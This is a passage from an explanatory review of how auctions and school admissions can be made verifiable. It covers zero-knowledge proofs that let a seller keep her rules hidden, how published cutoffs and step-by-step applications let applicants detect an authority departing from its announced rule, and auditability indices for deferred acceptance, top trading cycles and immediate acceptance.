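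Their alternative uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The seller first publishes a coded version of her rules that she can't change later, along with a proof that truthful reporting is in participants' interest. After they report, she announces the outcome and proves that it follows from those rules. The basic version hides the rules, but the operator still sees the reports. The 2023 version of the paper describes an extension that hides both.

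If a seller adds a secret minimum price to a second-price auction with bids of 90, 60 and 40, what she has to reveal depends on that price.

- If it is above 90, there is no sale, and she proves only that it is above 90.
- If it is between 60 and 90, the 90 bidder pays it, so the seller reveals it.
- If it is 60 or less, the 90 bidder pays 60, and the seller proves only that the minimum is no higher than that.

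To commit to a price, the seller writes it in binary and encodes each digit separately. Everyone knows two randomly chosen numbers, g and h. For each digit, she picks a secret exponent r, divides gʳ (for a 0) or hʳ (for a 1) by a huge prime, and publishes the remainder. She can later show which digit she committed to by revealing r. To open the same digit as both a 0 and a 1, she would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is assumed to be too hard for any available computer.

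She can then prove that a secret number is at least as large as another number without revealing the secret one. Suppose the secret price is 6, or 110 in binary, and the highest bid is 4. She has to show that the price is at least 5, or 101. For each 1 in 101, her price must have a 1 in the same place or in an earlier place where 101 has a 0. The first digit of 110 is a 1, as required. The last digit is a 0, but the middle digit is a 1 where 101 has a 0. A standard procedure lets her prove that at least one of the last two digits is a 1 without showing which.

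### Cost, speed and trust

*Contextually Private Mechanisms* objects that cryptography can be computationally demanding, which matters most for advertising auctions because they finish in a fraction of a second. In the Danish auction, some farmers' computers took up to a minute to encode a bid, but that hardly matters in a market that opens about once a year. The number of secure comparisons in that auction depended only on the number of prices. In an ordinary first- or second-price auction it grows with the number of bidders, so a large auction could be too slow. Canetti and colleagues say their simple examples could run on a smartwatch, but these examples prove facts about a few prices and don't process thousands of secret bids.

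Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that their auction doesn't show the method is commercially viable, because a research team did the work for free. But they argue that developers need to build the system only once and could spread the cost over many auctions.

Gaining participants' trust is harder. Haupt and Hitzig cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that their messages are end-to-end encrypted. Canetti and colleagues point to the lock symbol in web browsers, which people have relied on for three decades without understanding the mathematics. They suggest that a reputable organisation could write the auction software and independent experts could check it, though participants would still have to trust the software on their own computers.

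Quantum computers could in principle break codes that rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. Other codes are available, but switching to them later wouldn't protect reports that somebody has already copied. In an ascending auction, the winner never has to reveal the most they would pay, so there is no record of it to decode.

Hiding reports can also weaken incentives. Canetti and colleagues warn that without a trusted intermediary or physical devices, participants usually need extra moves, which they can use to threaten each other, as in the two-round auction with commitments. The Danish farmers could not make such threats because each submitted a single coded report and the three organisations ran the rest of the protocol. Participants still have to work out a full report and recognise that honesty is safe, as they do with sealed envelopes.

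### Whether people act differently when they reveal less

There is little direct evidence that greater privacy changes how people bid or whether they take part. After the Danish farmers had bid, an online survey asked whether they agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important to them. Of those who answered, 78% agreed, 3% disagreed and 18% didn't know. This shows that people with money at stake can care about privacy, but not that they would have bid differently without it. The survey also missed anyone who had stayed away from the auction. Bogetoft and colleagues argue that the mere fear of Danisco misusing the bids could have distorted them, but they had no similar auction without privacy protection for comparison.

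In the SpectrumCo case, a bidder profited from what others revealed, but the case does not show that the others held back because of it. Workplace research cited by Canetti and colleagues comes closer to testing behaviour. Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that employees put in less effort when they came to believe that their peers earned more. Information about other people can therefore change what participants do, but employees' reactions to colleagues' pay are weak evidence of how a firm would bid if its rivals might learn its costs.

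## Whether applicants can check a school assignment

In 2020, Boston's public school authority wrongly rejected dozens of applicants to the city's most prestigious schools, which admit students by score. *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller, 2026) reports that a student's tutor found the error after noticing that the student's grades did not match the official admissions score. *Credibility in school choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) traces the error to a grading system and counts more than 100 affected applicants in 2019 and 2020, some of whom got places they were not eligible for. Despite an external audit, the authority made a similar mistake in 2023 and misinformed dozens more students about whether they could apply.

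The tutor could find the error because it was in the student's own record. Applicants don't normally see other people's rankings and scores, so mistakes and favours in those records are harder to notice. In 2020, a new computer system in Gothenburg, Sweden, miscalculated how close children lived to schools, which led to nearly 450 wrong assignments. In Chicago, nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary school admissions failed an official audit for 2016–17. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, quote the auditors' findings that many principals didn't know all the rules and others knowingly broke them. One principal had improperly admitted her four children, her niece and her nephew.

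An applicant may doubt that the authority worked out her place correctly, or that it ran the announced procedure at all. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* (Hakimov and Raghavan, 2026) calls the first the verifiability problem and the second the transparency problem. A procedure is verifiable if each applicant can confirm that her own place is correct under the announced rules. It is transparent if at least one applicant would detect any departure from those rules. The distinction matters because an applicant who checks her own place usually has to trust some of the authority's figures, and an authority that secretly ran a different procedure can publish figures that make her place look correct.

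### Combining cutoffs with single applications

Hakimov and Raghavan found two ways to let applicants check their assignments without disclosing anyone's ranking or priority. The authority can publish each school's cutoff, and each applicant can then check that she got her favourite among the schools whose cutoffs she meets. Alternatively, the authority can ask applicants for one school at a time and tell them the result, as in iterative deferred acceptance. An applicant who was rejected by every school she prefers to her assignment knows that she could not have done better.

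Neither method is enough to solve the transparency problem, as a small example shows. Ann and Ben are the only applicants, schools X and Y have one place each, and both applicants prefer either school to none.

| Applicant | Favourite school | Score at X | Score at Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Y | 90 | 70 |
| Ben | X | 70 | 90 |

The authority announces deferred acceptance with applicants proposing. Ann and Ben would then apply to different schools and both get their favourite. But suppose the authority secretly lets the schools propose instead. School X makes an offer to Ann and school Y makes one to Ben. Each accepts their only offer, which is from their second choice.

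If the authority collects ranked lists and publishes cutoffs, it can truthfully announce that the lowest admitted score at both schools was 90. Ann has only 70 at Y, so she concludes that X was the best she could get. Ben concludes that Y was the best he could get, so neither finds anything wrong when checking their place.

If the authority instead takes one application at a time and publishes no cutoffs, it can tell Ann Y has rejected her and tell Ben X has rejected him. Each then applies to the other school and gets in. Ann assumes Ben got into Y ahead of her, and Ben assumes Ann got into X ahead of him. They can't both be right, but neither can detect this without knowing what the other was told.

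If the authority publishes cutoffs after every round of applications, Ann and Ben see the same cutoffs. To reject them both, it has to announce a cutoff above 70 at Y for Ann and above 70 at X for Ben, or they will see that they qualify. But a school with a free place has a cutoff of zero, so both schools appear to be full after a single round. Ann knows that neither school has taken her and that Ben can hold only one place, so she detects the lie.

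Ann can catch the authority by counting because the market is so small. Hakimov and Raghavan's main result is that public cutoffs and single-school questions together solve the transparency problem in a model that covers many common admissions systems. They show how to apply the method to deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and immediate acceptance (the "Boston mechanism"), in which every acceptance is immediately final. According to a seminar abstract by Hakimov, the guarantee covers an authority that switches to another mechanism as well as one that gives out false information. A laboratory experiment strongly supported the proposed solutions.

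### What an authority commits to when it collects ranked lists

Möller studies what applicants can detect when the authority announces a strategy-proof rule and runs it as a direct mechanism. In the main model, applicants know everyone's scores and see the whole assignment, but they don't know each other's rankings. As in Akbarpour and Li's auctions, a departure from the announced rule goes undetected if each participant can find an innocent explanation for what she sees. But Möller makes no assumption about the authority's motives, so honest mistakes count as departures too.

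Very few rules are transparent under these conditions. Möller proved that a strategy-proof rule that is also efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, is transparent only if it is a sequential dictatorship. In a sequential dictatorship, participants choose one after another, and what earlier participants received determines who chooses next. Deferred acceptance, the only stable strategy-proof rule, is transparent only when it amounts to a serial dictatorship, in which the order of choosing is fixed.

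Dictatorships are transparent because participants can reconstruct the order of choosing from the published assignment. If the authority breaks the rule, the first person in the order who gets the wrong school can see that a school she prefers was still available at her turn.

Möller shows how an authority could depart from top trading cycles undetected, using two students in the same position as Ann and Ben. Ann has first claim to X but wants Y, and Ben has first claim to Y but wants X, so the rule should let them swap. The authority instead leaves Ann with X and Ben with Y. Neither student can detect this, because Ann can suppose that Ben liked Y best and kept it, and Ben can suppose the same about Ann and X. Möller suggests that an authority might announce an efficient rule to encourage participation while pursuing a hidden aim, such as balance between regions or social groups.

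The authority can make the same departure under deferred acceptance, but it has much less freedom to do so. Möller proved that a departure from deferred acceptance is safe exactly when it always produces a stable assignment.

1. If the assignment is unstable, some student can see the problem herself, such as a lower-scoring student at a school she prefers. She knows that deferred acceptance never produces this, whatever the others report.
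2. If the assignment is stable, each student can suppose that everyone else got their first choice. Deferred acceptance would then have led to exactly this assignment, because it selects the stable assignment that applicants like best, and none of the others could do better.

An authority that announces deferred acceptance therefore commits itself to a stable outcome, though not necessarily the best one for applicants. Announcing top trading cycles doesn't commit it to an efficient outcome in the same way. A student needs only her own ranking to see that the authority has ignored her priority, but to spot a missed swap she would also need another student's ranking, which she doesn't know.

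This commitment holds even if students see only their own scores, their own place and the published cutoffs. Suppose the authority admits a favoured student with a score of 60 to school X and rejects Dan, who has 75 and wants to go there. If it announces a cutoff above 60, the favoured student can tell that she shouldn't have been admitted, and if it announces 60 or less, Dan can tell that he should have been admitted.

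The argument assumes that the favoured student will react to a false cutoff. If her family has paid a bribe, she has a reason to keep quiet, and the authority can safely announce a cutoff of 80. Möller acknowledges that bribing participants to cover up a departure falls outside the model. If everyone's scores and places were public, Dan could expose the favour without her help.

Möller also considers an authority that can guarantee that the procedure it actually uses is strategy-proof. Deferred acceptance is then fully transparent, because no other stable rule is strategy-proof. The authority can't, for example, secretly let the schools propose. Top trading cycles may still not be transparent if there are at least four students. Suppose Ann and Cleo have the two highest scores at X, and Ben and Dan have the two highest at Y. The authority can refuse Ann and Ben their swap. If Ann tries to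 force it by reporting that X is unacceptable to her, the authority can give X to Cleo, and Ben will see nothing wrong.

### How many applicants would have to compare notes

Ann and Ben would discover the missed swap if they told each other their rankings. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, measure how many applicants have to pool what they know to expose a departure. A group detects a departure if its members' rankings, scores and places, taken together, could not have occurred under the announced rule, whatever everyone else reported. The auditability index of a rule φ is

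max min {|G| : group G detects μ},

where the minimum is over groups G, and the maximum is over all possible sets of rankings and scores and all assignments μ that differ from the correct one. It is therefore the size of the smallest group that can expose the departure that is hardest to detect. The table gives the index for N applicants.

| Rule | Applicants needed in the hardest case |
|---|---|
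| Serial dictatorship | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance | 2 |
| Some sequential dictatorships | N − 1 |
| Deferred acceptance | N |
| Top trading cycles | N |

In a serial dictatorship, the first person in the order to get the wrong place can compare information with the person who got the place she should have had. Because that person comes later in the order, the two of them can prove that the rule was not followed. Grigoryan and Möller use a similar argument for immediate acceptance. The applicant who wrongly holds a place either ranked the school lower than the rightful applicant did, or ranked it equally high but has a lower score there.

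Deferred acceptance is much harder to check because one application can set off a chain of rejections. Suppose the example also includes Cleo and a third school, Z.

| School | Priority order |
|---|---|
| X | Ann, Cleo, Ben |
| Y | Ben, Cleo, Ann |
| Z | Cleo, Ann, Ben |

Ann's first choice is Y, Ben's is X and Cleo's is Z, so all three should get their first choice. The authority again gives X to Ann, Y to Ben and Z to Cleo. Ann and Ben compare their preferences and find that each wanted the other's place. This doesn't prove that the assignment is wrong, because Cleo might have ranked Y first and Z second. School Y would then have taken Cleo instead of Ann, who would have moved to X and displaced Ben. Ben would have moved to Y and displaced Cleo, who would have ended up at Z. Ann and Ben can't rule this out without knowing Cleo's ranking. In a larger market, any applicant outside the group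 might have started such a chain, so every applicant has to take part in the check.

Top trading cycles has a similar weakness when many people should trade in a single loop. If the authority leaves them all with their original objects, a group checking the assignment can't rule out that someone outside the group broke the loop by preferring to keep her own object.

A low index makes departures easier to detect when an auditor examines only some of the applicants. An auditor who examines a random half has about a one in four chance of including a particular pair, which gives immediate acceptance some protection against any departure. The hardest departures from deferred acceptance would escape even an auditor who examined 99% of applicants. A low index also protects privacy, because an auditor could prove a departure in court by revealing two people's reports instead of everyone's.

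Grigoryan and Möller find in their longer paper that the index for deferred acceptance stays at N even if the authority publishes the whole assignment, every ranking and the cutoffs, leaving only individual scores private. This doesn't contradict Möller's result, because the index depends on the departure that is hardest to expose. In the example with Cleo, that departure leads to a stable assignment. The index is therefore a poor guide to how easily applicants would notice the authority admitting someone over an applicant with a higher score.

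The same contrast appears in auctions. Two bidders can together expose any departure from the rules of a first-price auction, but exposing one in a second-price auction may require all the bidders.

### Checking reserved places in China

Chinese high school admissions are a test of whether an authority needs to ask for preferences in steps at all. High schools there select students by exam score but reserve places, typically half or more, for graduates of particular middle schools. The authorities publish separate cutoffs for open and reserved places. *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions* (Hu and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2025 dispute in Shenzhen, in which a family reportedly discovered that an ineligible student from their daughter's middle school had received a reserved place they believed should have been hers.

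Hu and Zhang looked for mechanisms in which every student can use her own score and the published cutoffs to confirm both her school and the type of place she holds. The school is easy to confirm if the assignment is stable, because each student is then at her favourite of the schools where she meets either the open cutoff or the one for her group. The type of place is harder to confirm, because a student may meet both cutoffs.

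One example in the paper has a single school with two places, one reserved for group A and one for group B. Six students apply. Those in group A scored 95, 85 and 80, and those in group B scored 90, 75 and 70 (the scores are added here for illustration). The table shows three stable ways to fill the places, with students identified by their scores.

| Method | Open places | Reserved for A | Reserved for B | Cutoffs: open, A, B |
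|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved places first | 85, 80 | 95 | 90 | 80, 95, 90 |
| Open places first | 95, 90 | 85 | 75 | 90, 85, 75 |
| Mixed | 95, 85 | 80 | 90 | 85, 80, 90 |

If students know that the school fills reserved places first, they can work out which kind of place each admitted student has. An admitted student who meets her group's reserved cutoff has a reserved place, and any other has an open one. If the school fills open places first, they check the open cutoff first instead. In the mixed case, neither test works for everyone. Students who checked reserved cutoffs first would conclude that the student with 95 has a reserved place, when she has an open one. If they checked the open cutoff first, they would wrongly conclude that the student with 90 has an open place.

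The method also affects who gets in. If the school fills the open places first, it admits the group B student who scored 75 instead of the group A student who scored 80. With the other two methods, the school admits the four highest scorers, so the reserved places make no difference.

Many Chinese cities fill the two types of place in separate stages, so students can tell which type they have from the stage in which they were admitted. Hu and Zhang call these mechanisms sequential, but students submit their lists for every stage before the first one begins, so no question depends on an earlier answer. Students can lose out by ranking schools honestly, because those who get a place in the first stage can't get a better one in the second.

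Hu and Zhang show that a single ranked list can avoid this problem and still let students check their places. They study strategy-proof mechanisms that never give a student a school she finds unacceptable. Essentially the only verifiable single-stage ones are deferred acceptance with reserved places first and deferred acceptance with open places first. They recommend the second because it uses a school's reserved places only for students who could not get an open place there.

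Ranked lists and cutoffs are therefore enough to solve the verifiability problem, even with several types of place. But Hu and Zhang assume that the published cutoffs are true, so their result doesn't protect applicants from an authority that lies about them. Applicants also can't tell from a cutoff whether a student with a reserved place belongs to the group it is for, which was the complaint in Shenzhen.

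### Hiding a favour from the other applicants

Sirguiado and Xie study an authority that wants to help particular students and may publish only part of the assignment. Each student knows the priorities and her own ranking, and sees her own place and perhaps some of the others'. They call a mechanism credible if no undetected departure from the announced rule would make any student better off. This definition doesn't cover the missed swap between Ann and Ben, because that departure makes both of them worse off.

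If everyone sees the whole assignment, deferred acceptance is the only stable mechanism that is credible. A departure from it goes undetected only if the resulting assignment is stable, and deferred acceptance gives every applicant the best place she could have in any stable assignment. Even then, immediate acceptance and top trading cycles are not credible, nor is efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, in which students waive some of their priorities so that others can get better places.

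If students see only their own places, top trading cycles and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance become more credible than deferred acceptance. Whenever the authority could secretly help someone under either of them, it could also do so under deferred acceptance, but the reverse is not true. Students can no longer see whether somebody with lower priority took a place they wanted. Unlike an efficient rule, deferred acceptance also sometimes leaves gains that the authority could give to a favoured student.

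Sirguiado and Xie believe that real systems are closer to this case than to full disclosure, and conclude that the efficient rules may be preferable where credibility is a concern. But they don't consider cutoffs, which many authorities publish. By Möller's argument, publishing cutoffs, whether true or false, would expose any unstable departure from deferred acceptance unless the favoured student helps conceal it. Since a stable departure can't help anyone, cutoffs should make deferred acceptance credible without revealing where each student went.

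Sirguiado and Xie also find that deferred acceptance is more credible than immediate acceptance, whatever students can see, but Grigoryan and Möller's index ranks the two in the opposite order. The difference comes from whether students check alone or together. Suppose a rejected student sees someone with a lower score at her second-choice school. Under deferred acceptance, she knows at once that something is wrong. Under immediate acceptance, he may have been admitted because he ranked the school first. She can't rule this out alone, but the two of them can settle it by comparing lists.

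Lotteries also make assignments harder to check. Many school systems put applicants into broad priority groups and draw lots within each. In 2015, officials in Washington, D.C., approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the lottery. Sirguiado and Xie show that deferred acceptance is no longer credible if students know only their own position in the draw, even when the authority publishes the whole assignment.

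Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have equal priority at X, and the draw there puts Cleo first, Ann second and Ben third. Cleo prefers Z and gets it. Ann should get X, but the authority gives it to Ben and sends Ann to Y. Ann knows she came second in the draw, but Ben could have come first. Ben knows he came last, but Ann and Cleo might both have preferred other schools. Ann could detect the favour only if the authority published enough of the lottery results to show that she was ahead of Ben.

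### How much the steps add to publication

Most of the protection in these results comes from what the authority publishes. If it publishes true cutoffs, students who submit ranked lists can check their own places just as well as students who apply to one school at a time. Cutoffs also stop an authority that has announced deferred acceptance from passing over a higher-scoring applicant, unless the applicant it favours keeps quiet. Asking students for their choices in steps can replace cutoffs only when the aim is to let students check their own places and the authority answers honestly. Without public figures, the authority can give each applicant different information, as a dishonest auctioneer can with telephone bidders.

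Seeing the steps helps applicants most when the authority departs from the announced rule in a way that respects everyone's priorities but leaves applicants worse off. For example, applicants can tell that the authority let the schools propose if it publishes cutoffs after every round, but not from the final cutoffs alone. The gain is probably larger for top trading cycles, because announcing that rule doesn't commit the authority to an efficient outcome. Möller recounts that when Boston chose deferred acceptance over top trading cycles in 2005, one objection to top trading cycles was that trading behind the scenes would make the process less transparent. Hakimov and Raghavan's method would make much of that trading visible.

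However, neither cutoffs nor steps would have revealed Boston's error in 2020, because a correct procedure that starts from wrong scores produces cutoffs that fit those scores. The tutor found the error only by comparing a student's official score with her grades. Applicants can make the same check under any mechanism if the authority shows them how it calculated their scores.
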